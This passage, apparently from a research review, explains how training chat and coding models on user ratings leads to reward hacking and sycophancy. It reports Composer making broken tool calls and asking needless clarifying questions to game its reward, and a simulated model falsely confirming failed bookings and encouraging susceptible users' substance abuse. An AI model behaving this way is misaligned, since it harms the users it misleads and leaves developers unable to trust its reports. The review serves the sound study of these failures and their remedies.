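Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's AI characters, gave user signal models a smaller role. Their main reward model learned from annotators' comparisons. The models that predicted a thumbs-up, or whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, only helped to choose training examples through rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several answers to a real prompt, and the reward scores are used to rank them. The best answer enters the training set if its score is high enough, and the chat model learns to imitate it.

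Han and colleagues' training also picked the best of several answers, so the two methods differ in degree. They repeated the choice over thousands of steps, using answers from a model that training had already shifted towards earning hearts. Nie and colleagues built a new set of examples for each release and used the predicted thumbs-up as only one of the scores for ranking them. A fault in the thumbs model could still favour the warmest farewell in a batch, but training would not keep optimising for that score directly.

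Nie and colleagues chose this limited role because they had found biases in their thumbs data and because version 12 of their model had failed. A reward model based on user traffic preferred version 12's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, based on internal traffic, preferred the new answers only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. They concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the first reward model could not judge reliably, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65%. The reward models were trained on annotators' preferences, so replacing users with annotators does not remove the problem.

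Some changes in style don't come from the reward. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text given to the reward model, so that emoji could not affect the score. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chat model's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Learning directly from single labels

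A developer can also train a language model without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO requires pairs of answers, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) for single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

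For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. Let z be the KL divergence, the model's general drift, which serves as the reference point. KTO gives the answer a value of

λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if it is desirable, and

λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable,

and training raises the average value. A liked answer gains value when its probability rises faster than the model drifts in general. If training raises r and z together, nothing is gained, so the model has to pick up what is specific to the liked answers.

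The curve σ is flat at both ends, so a label loses its influence once the probability of the answer has changed a great deal. This offers some protection against mistakes. An accidental thumbs-up on a garbled answer has little effect if other examples have already made such answers very unlikely. But a valuable label can also have little effect, for example when a user checks the café's figures and presses thumbs-down after hundreds of other users' ratings have made that kind of answer much more likely.

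The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of the two labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the desirable examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. If four out of five labels are thumbs-up, as in the ratings of Claude, each thumbs-down should count 2.7 to 4 times as much as a thumbs-up.

KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama, it still outperformed DPO after 90% of the desirable examples were discarded. But the labels came from existing preference datasets, which were split into single answers. The experiments therefore show that labels on single answers can be enough to train on, but they don't test the casual ratings that users give in a live product.

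When labels contradict each other, KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority. If 60% of users like a reply that approves of the café plan and 40% prefer one that questions it, training makes the model more likely to approve of the plan for all users. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. KTO isn't tied to users' approval, however, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

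### Learning from what the user writes next

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy, but a written complaint may also give the reason. Liu and colleagues used the content of such complaints for training. If a café owner replies that the assistant forgot wages, for example, a language model writes a new answer that includes them. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give the improved answer to her original question. To do this, Liu and colleagues built sets of 1,000 conversation excerpts from public chat logs.

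The new answer's value for training depends on the complaint it responds to. Adding wages would help anyone who plans a café. But if the café owner had written that the assistant should be more encouraging, the same procedure would teach it to encourage people from the start. The complaint from the user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe but hadn't said so would teach it to leave out the cheese for everyone. The title of Liu and colleagues' paper calls user feedback "noisy as a learning signal".

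*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* combines such messages with the user's earlier conversations, so that the assistant can learn what a particular person wants. This would suit the vegan better, since her preference need not affect other people's recipes. The method improved on strong alternatives when the researchers measured results for individual users. They trained on a fixed set of conversations. They expect major gains from letting a deployed model keep learning from its own users, but they did not test this.

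### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, repeatedly retrains its programming model, Composer, using programmers' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is the company's own account of the process. Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from its interactions with programmers and converts the programmers' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model and tests whether anything important has become worse. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

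The speed matters because reactions to an older version are less useful for training. They concern mistakes that the current version may no longer make. Nie and colleagues measured a related effect at Meta. When they took their training prompts from conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones, engagement depth rose by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor found that edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may be why people complained less. An edit that stays in the code may still contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

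Cursor's model Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which the call was invalid, and this made broken calls better than likely failures. For example, if a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

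In the other, subtler case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it risked no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of the questions were useful, since a programmer's request can be ambiguous, but the reward favoured asking no matter how often Composer did it. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

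Meta's training on hearts roughly halved the number of questions at the end of answers, while Cursor's training on edits led the model to ask too many questions. Neither reward measured whether the model needed to ask the user a question.

### Treating susceptible users differently

Training on feedback can also change how an assistant treats a small group of users while leaving the rest unaffected. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. One language model played the users and gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The team used KTO to train a second model, a small Llama 3, on these ratings. They then collected ratings on new conversations with the trained model and trained it again.

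Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users in a therapy-like setting who wanted support for something harmful, such as substance abuse. In a booking setting, it was telling users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed where they couldn't see it. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views and to leave out the disadvantages when someone asked about trying something risky.

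At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then tried a more realistic version of the therapy setting, in which as few as 2% did. Each conversation included background notes, which might suggest that the user was easily convinced or made her own decisions. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users, even when the notes didn't explicitly describe them as gullible, and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others.

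Even so small a group can matter, because a model can get more reward by treating it differently. Suppose that 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice satisfies 98% of users. To satisfy the rest as well, it has to encourage them instead, so training rewards it for using any clue that tells the two groups apart. If it could do this perfectly, the developer would see satisfaction rise from 98% to 100%.

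Standard tests gave little warning. Training often had no effect on the models' scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared entirely. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, in some runs as much as 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's benchmark scores.
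- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting it put an end to the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

The simulated users rewarded harmful answers by design, and Williams and colleagues call the setting about risky choices unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the models were small by current standards, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. The argument requires only that a few real users reward answers that harm them. The thumbs data from *Who's in Charge?* makes this plausible, since conversations that could weaken a user's judgement received more positive ratings than average. In a real product, clues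 about who these users are could come from their messages or from a feature that remembers earlier chats. Annotators are less exposed to this targeting because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

Han and colleagues have since trained a model on the reactions of real users. This led to farewells, a much milder behavior than encouraging drug use, but both arose because the reward depended on the user's reaction, whatever its cause. Han and colleagues broke down their live results by type of conversation but not by type of user, so they would probably have missed a change that affected only a few people.

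### Do real users make reward hacking easier to detect?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also less likely to succeed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas programmers trying to finish a job are less likely to accept cheating, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want.

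*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on the system that recommends short videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou, goes further and claims that rewards defined directly from user behaviour avoid reward hacking because they don't use a reward model. Its own experiments give reason for doubt. The reward was based mainly on how long people watched each video. In a first test, watch time on the main app rose by 1.1% while comments fell by 5.0%. Comments recovered once the training data included the system's own recommendations. Even then, the watch-time reward raised them by only 0.9%, while a reward model that combined several goals raised them by 15.5%. The watch-time reward did slightly better on total time in the app. Removing the reward model removes one source of error, but watch time is still a proxy for satisfaction, and training still favours watch time because that is what the reward measures.

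Meta's live test is evidence against Cursor's argument, because the version with the most needless goodbyes also received the most hearts from real users and so looked like the best of the three. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading answers and counting words. The false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' simulation would be even harder to catch from ratings, because a traveller would give her thumbs-up long before she discovered the booking was false.

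Live use helps when the developer also tracks something that the reward doesn't include. Cursor discovered the needless questions because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. Version 12 of Meta's characters scored unusually well on one reward model, but the live test showed that people were using it less. Programmers also find many faults quickly, because they run the code. An assistant that approves of unsound café plans could pass both kinds of check, because its users would be pleased and might well come back, and the developer's logs wouldn't record which cafés had closed.

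## Why a signal that serves evaluation can fail in training

Han and colleagues' heart classifier worked well for evaluation. Its average scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live hearts across ten versions of Meta's assistant, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. But when the team made the classifier part of the reward, the assistant began saying goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation.

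The classifier presumably favoured goodbyes in both cases. This did little harm in the evaluation, because nothing in particular would have made the ten versions differ in how often they said goodbye. But training on the score made goodbyes more common.

Evaluation averages scores over the answers a model already gives, while training searches for whatever answers score highest. A fault in the signal that affects one answer in a hundred hardly changes the average, but training can find the answers that benefit from the fault and make them more common.

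| | Evaluation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Do users like the new version more than the old one? | Which of all possible answers would score highest? |
| Who rates | Users, who rate answers they receive | Usually a reward model, which imitates past raters and scores every new answer |
| Ratings needed | About 12,300 per version to measure a difference to within one percentage point, if both are near 80% positive | Enough to predict reactions to answers nobody has rated (Meta used a million labelled messages) |
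| Random noise | Widens the margin of error, which more ratings reduce | Slows learning, which more ratings also help |
| Consistent bias | Cancels out if it helps both versions equally | Grows, because training makes the favoured answers more common |
| When the model changes in response | Does not arise within a single test | The model gives answers unlike those that people rated, so the score becomes less reliable |

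Suppose the old and new versions both agree with the user in half of their answers. Users rate agreement generously, which raises both scores by the same amount, so the difference between the scores still reflects other improvements. The difference stops reflecting those improvements if the new version agrees more often than the old one, which training on the ratings can cause.

### How training enlarges a small bias

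*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution for training with the usual penalty on drift, β times the KL divergence. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β).

A smaller β means a weaker penalty on drift, so a given difference in reward has more effect.

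Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write an agreeable answer about the café plan and a candid one, and raters comparing the two prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.20/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreeable share, if it starts at 50% | Agreeable share, if it starts at 10% |
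|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

If β is 1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model agrees exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. If β is 0.05, it almost always agrees, although raters chose the candid answer 45% of the time.

The difference comes from the penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. Moving from agreeing half the time to always agreeing raises the average reward by 0.10 and the KL divergence by ln 2, or 0.69. When β is 1, the penalty for this move is 0.69, far more than the gain. When β is 0.05, the penalty is only 0.035, so moving nearly all the way is worthwhile.

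The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 55% preference exactly, that the two answers don't differ in any other way the reward model scores, and that training reaches the optimum, which real training usually doesn't. The values of β can also only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

A developer who watched only the approval rate might not notice a shift toward agreeable answers. If users gave a positive rating to 82% of agreeable answers and 78% of candid ones, an increase in the agreeable share from 50% to 88% would raise the overall rate from 80% to about 81.5%. The developer would see a modest improvement even though the assistant now questioned far fewer plans.

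Training can enlarge a good preference in the same way. Suppose raters can see the mistake in another café plan, and this raises the candid answer's reward by 0.50. The candid answer then leads by 0.30, and with a β of 0.05 the agreeable share falls from 50% to about 0.2%. Training on the same raters' scores can therefore make an assistant very candid about mistakes that people notice and very agreeable about those they miss.

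Picking the best of several answers can enlarge a bias even faster. Han and colleagues' training picked from four. If half of all answers were agreeable, and every agreeable answer scored above every candid one by any margin, the winner would be agreeable 94% of the time, because all four answers would be candid only 6% of the time. Real scores overlap, so the effect would be smaller.

### When averages point the wrong way

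Strong training can produce flattery even when candid answers have a higher average reward. Suppose that half of the assistant's answers question the café plan, and each of these has a reward of 0.1. The other half approve of it. One in twenty of the approving answers calls the owner a born entrepreneur and has a reward of 1, while the rest have a reward of 0, so the average for approving answers is 0.05.

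Although the approving answers have the lower average reward, at 0.05, training can still increase approval. With a β of 1, approval falls slightly, from 50% to 49.6%. But with a β of 0.1, the answers that call her a born entrepreneur grow from 2.5% of the total to 99.7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general condition for prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief. At the optimum, training has made agreement with the user more common if and only if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that don't. Comparing average rewards is enough when the penalty on drift (β) is strong, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome, as in the example.

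The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce, so the change is small.

Shapira and colleagues also show how the reward depends on the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the average reward is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. Counting which answer wins more often isn't enough to determine this, because raters may slightly prefer agreement in most comparisons but reject a few agreeing answers so strongly that the average reward is higher for correction.

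To measure how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual tests and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

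They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They had measured the rewards on answers from a different model, so the result doesn't depend on scoring the same answers twice.

These experiments support the mechanism but don't measure how much sycophancy user ratings cause. The reward models weren't trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product, and the 128 answers to each prompt were written to specification. The main test also selected among finished answers instead of training a model. A checkpoint from reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the starting model, which fits the theory but is only one comparison.

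Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as users do, because a rater who shares a mistaken belief in the prompt will tend to favour answers that agree with it. They call this a conjecture and did not test it, though the difference between Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers is consistent with it.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

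The café example assumes a reward model that predicts raters perfectly. A real one makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. The result is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to predict stops improving or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT work instead and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised a language model against each one. As optimisation continued, the scores from the small models kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

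When the language model wrote n answers and a small reward model chose the best one, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks when d is a/(2b) and is back where it started when d is twice as large. Because d is a square root, the whole gain has disappeared once the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

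Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty on drift limited the damage, much as stopping early did, but didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Simple random noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with it, only more slowly. If the noise varied as much as quality did, half of every increase in the small model's score would reflect a real gain in quality. Since the gold score fell, either the noise didn't fit these assumptions or some of the errors were systematic.

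Removing the separate reward model doesn't make ratings safe to train on, because later work found the same pattern in methods without one. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. Performance rose and then fell as the models drifted further from their starting point. When the penalty on drift was weak, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model was affected most, and correcting for the length of the summaries didn't solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a later survey, concludes that over-optimisation persists across RLHF, direct methods such as DPO, and selection among finished answers.

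Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much more data can help. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. In their theory, the largest possible gain in gold score grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Allowing more drift helps only if there is enough data to support it, and the benefit of more data grows slowly. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

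Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results well. It still held, though slightly less closely, when they randomly reversed 33.6% of the labels. They selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and have not yet confirmed the result by training a language model or by using human preferences.

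### More ratings remove noise but not bias

Random errors partly cancel out. If a third of all labels are reversed at random, a real preference of 70% appears in the data as 57%. The better answer still wins more often, and enough comparisons will show it.

A consistent bias in ratings remains however many are collected. With 100 comparisons, a 55% preference for the agreeable answer is hard to distinguish from an even split, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points. With 100,000 comparisons, the margin is about 0.3 points, and a reward model can learn the preference precisely. Collecting more ratings would make training favour agreement more reliably.

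Developers sometimes test labels by checking whether several raters agree. This removes careless mistakes but not a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this about annotators, whose shared working conditions may bias them all in the same direction. Users who like being told they are right would also tend to agree in their ratings.

The experiments on over-optimisation don't cover this problem. In them, a gold model stands in for human raters and its scores count as the truth, so they measure only the harm from imitating raters badly. A reward model that predicted the café owner's ratings perfectly would still reward the assistant for approving her plan.

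### When a high score stopped predicting success

Version 12 of Meta's AI characters was a case of over-optimisation in a live product. A reward model based on user traffic rated it higher 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. With version 11, engagement depth had risen by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%.

The reward model that preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time was based on internal traffic from people such as contractors, user researchers and content specialists who tried out the characters. If the answers had improved in general, both reward models should have preferred them. Nie and colleagues now treat a large difference between the two models' scores, or an unusually high score from either, as a warning sign.

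Version 12 also used a lot of emoji. For the next versions, the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce them, and aimed for lower win rates, ideally around 60%. Engagement improved again, but because the team made both changes at once, the results don't show how much the lower win rates contributed.

The 0.95 correlation for hearts is a useful contrast. Han and colleagues' ten versions had not been trained directly for the score used to judge them, whereas version 12 had been trained heavily towards one of its scores. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the products and the measures of success also differed.

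The two cases also failed at different points. With version 12, the reward model seems to have wrongly predicted what people would respond to. The heart classifier still predicted correctly that the versions trained on it would earn more hearts, but a heart had become a weaker sign of a useful answer, since some now went to needless goodbyes.

A reward model can also become outdated as the product changes. Nie and colleagues' reward model from September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of the comparisons from live chats in its own batch of data. On the next three batches, collected up to December, it agreed on 50.0 to 51.3%, about the same as guessing. Models retrained with each new batch reached 63 to 67% on that batch. Both the chat models and the conversations changed over this period, so the decline can't all be due to training. Still, a developer can't assume a reward model will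 remain accurate for later versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

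OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one update. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably strengthened the shift towards agreement.

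An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a candid one, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.4 higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs reward 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.09 lower overall. If both have a weight of 0.5, it scores 0.05 higher. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the model would give the flattering answer 14% of the time under the first weights and 73% under the second.

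Testing changes separately can miss such a reversal. If two changes each moved the overall difference by 0.05 towards flattery, either one alone would leave the candid answer ahead by 0.04, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.01. OpenAI has published neither its weights nor the results of its separate tests, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

The company then tested the update on fixed sets of questions, including some that tested the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

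Expert testers also talked to the model. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, but some were concerned about its tone and style and said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the users in the test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on a model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If such training works at all, ratings should improve whether the answers have become more useful or only more flattering. OpenAI's A/B tests also cover side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but a user who enjoys flattery may also choose the flattering answer and come back.

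Suppose an update is equally likely to have made the answers better or only more flattering, and would pass the A/B test 90% of the time in either case. Passing the test leaves the chance that the answers are better at 50%. Now suppose 90% of better updates but only 20% of flattering ones would pass a separate test for sycophancy. Passing that test raises the chance to 82%. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, and the expert testers were the closest thing it had to an independent check.

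The evidence that thumbs caused the problem is incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of the changes may have played a part. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The most direct test would be to remove only the thumbs reward and train the model again, but the post doesn't report such an experiment.

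OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier in the same week, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping the company's models and doesn't mention a new reward. The two posts are compatible, since a company can use thumbs ratings in training and then add another reward based on them. But the longer post gives less reason to single out user feedback as the cause.

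User feedback also helped reveal the mistake. OpenAI monitored it, along with other signals, during the weekend after the release, when many more people were using the new version. The company doesn't say what kind of feedback this was. Written complaints can describe a problem that doesn't show up in the percentage of thumbs-up ratings, so collecting users' opinions remained useful even though rewarding the model for approval may have caused harm.

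### Would different signals put training and evaluation at odds?

There is a reasonable argument for using the same signal in training and evaluation. A developer who trains a model to please annotators and then judges it by users' ratings may spend months improving things that users don't care about. Han and colleagues make a similar complaint about ordinary RLHF. Other areas of machine learning also train and test on the same kind of label. For example, developers train a program to recognise cats on one set of labelled photographs and test it on another.

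Testing a cat classifier on new photographs works because the label is almost the same thing as the goal. A photograph labelled "cat" nearly always contains a cat, so the main danger is that the program has memorised its training examples, which new photographs will reveal. Similarly, an A/B test with new users shows whether the user signal model has predicted their reactions correctly. But it can't show whether those reactions are a good guide to the quality of the advice, because new users are likely to share the earlier users' liking for agreement.

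So thumbs ratings are still useful for evaluating a model trained on them. If the user signal model predicts an increase and the live ratings don't rise, the prediction was wrong. If they do rise, training achieved its immediate aim, but the developer needs another measure to find out whether the answers got better. In the café example, the developer could give the assistant business plans with known faults and count how many it points out. If approval rose while the assistant pointed out fewer faults, that would suggest it had learned to flatter users.

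The other measure has to have different flaws from the training signal. Nie and colleagues train with a reward model that scores one answer at a time, then evaluate with that model and another that compares two answers. Using both can reveal a weakness that only one model has. But both models learned from the same annotators' preferences, so they probably share any bias the annotators had.

Keeping thumbs-up ratings out of the reward doesn't fully remove the problem, because a team can also select for them when it chooses which version to release. A team that builds 20 versions and releases the one with the most thumbs-up ratings may pick the most flattering version without ever having trained on a rating. This selection is much weaker than training, which can choose among several answers at each of thousands of steps, but its effects can accumulate if each new version starts from the last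 winner.

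## Ways to use ratings without rewarding agreement

### Asking users a different question

A thumbs-up button doesn't specify what the user should rate, so a developer can instead ask separately whether the answer was correct, whether it was useful and whether she liked it. The café owner might then report that she liked the reply about her plan but couldn't tell whether the figures were right, and the developer would know to have someone else check them.

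Asking users to rate correctness separately from satisfaction probably won't achieve much on its own. Naveed and Fain asked about trust and satisfaction separately, and both scores fell together for the objective persona. A user who misses an error will also still tick "correct". Separate questions help most when a user enjoyed an answer but suspects it is flattery, so the form should include an "I can't tell" option.

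A developer can also ask raters for their reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer people preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. With only two options, a model can be right by luck, so Wang and colleagues gave extra reward when a correct choice came with a critique whose main points matched a person's. The resulting models chose correctly more often than models trained on the choices alone.

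Unlike a thumbs-up, a written reason would show whether a user liked an answer because "it reminded me about wages" or because "it believed in me". But few users press even a rating button, and paying people to write critiques is expensive. Wang and colleagues reduced the cost by using a small set of human critiques to train another model to predict critique scores. The method also copies any bias in those critiques, so if people sincerely write that an answer is better because it is supportive, the reward model learns to value support.

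### Asking again once the outcome is known

A rating given straight after a conversation depends on how the user expects the advice to turn out, and the advice shapes that expectation. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by making the user too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters the outcome before they gave a rating.

Waiting a year to see whether each café survives would be impractical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. In their main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. A chatbot describes three products, and the customer buys one or none. A language model played the customer, worked out what she would discover after buying, and only then chose the better of two conversations. The researchers trained some small Llama models on these choices and others on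 choices made before the outcome was known.

They also calculated how well each customer had done. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable product costs $1,000 scores 0.8. In a study with 200 people, the two kinds of training gave these results:

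| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that served them well.

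The task suited the method because a product either has a feature or lacks it. For the café, the simulator would have to forecast sales, and an overly optimistic forecast would still reward bad advice. But the assistant couldn't make the forecast more optimistic by flattering the owner, as long as the simulator wasn't given the conversation.

The method also changed sycophancy only slightly outside the shopping task. On a general benchmark, the sycophancy rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training on hindsight. Some flattery never has a visible outcome, as when an assistant blames a user's sister for a quarrel. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so their second rating couldn't reflect a good product they had missed. An assistant that talked people out of sound café plans could avoid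 a low rating for the same reason.

### Having experts check a sample

Expert review can find mistakes that users miss. In the earlier example, both models gave wrong answers 20% of the time, but users noticed half of Model A's mistakes and none of Model B's. An expert who checked 500 random answers from each model would find about 100 mistakes from each, so Model B's perfect rating would no longer make it look more accurate.

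The sample should come from all answers. If the expert checked only answers with a thumbs-up, she would find mistakes in 11% of Model A's and 20% of Model B's, and might wrongly conclude that Model A was more accurate. The rates differ because Model A's users didn't give a thumbs-up to some of its bad answers.

Programs can do some of this checking by running code or looking up whether a booking exists. Looking up the bookings would have exposed the false confirmations in Williams and colleagues' simulation. An accountant can check the café owner's arithmetic, but she may not know the café's street or how much risk the owner is willing to take.

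### Limiting what user signals can reward

Giving heart reactions less weight in training did less damage to Meta's assistant. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit over-optimisation, but they still regard reward hacking as an open problem.

When a developer adds weighted scores together, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a needless goodbye scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for hearts, while a useful answer scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3, the goodbye gets 0.55 and the useful answer 0.52, so training favours the goodbye.

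Han and colleagues propose counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. With a threshold of 0.6, the goodbye would get 0.28 and the useful answer would still get 0.52. They haven't tested this, and the helpfulness model would first have to score the answers to the heart prompts.

The threshold doesn't help if the helpfulness model also scores agreeable answers higher. An answer that approves of the café plan might then score 0.65 and pass, and hearts would again increase its reward. Even among answers that deserve to pass, the more flattering ones would get a higher reward.

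Using user signals to rank training examples, as Nie and colleagues do for Meta's AI characters, further limits the signals' influence. They tried five signals and kept two. Both correlated highly with the main reward model, so using them may have changed the choice of examples very little. Nie and colleagues credit this use of the signals with preventing over-optimisation, but they also made other changes after version 12 failed.

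### Warning signs during training

After version 12, Nie and colleagues adopted a 65% warning level to limit how often a reward model prefers a new version's answers to the old one's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this level corresponds to an average reward gap of about 0.6, compared with 0.4 for their 60% target and 0.9 for version 12.

The limit is easy to apply, but it is based on one failure in one product and the three more successful versions that followed. Another company's reward model might be less noisy and give a much better version 75%, so each developer would need to set its own limit from past releases.

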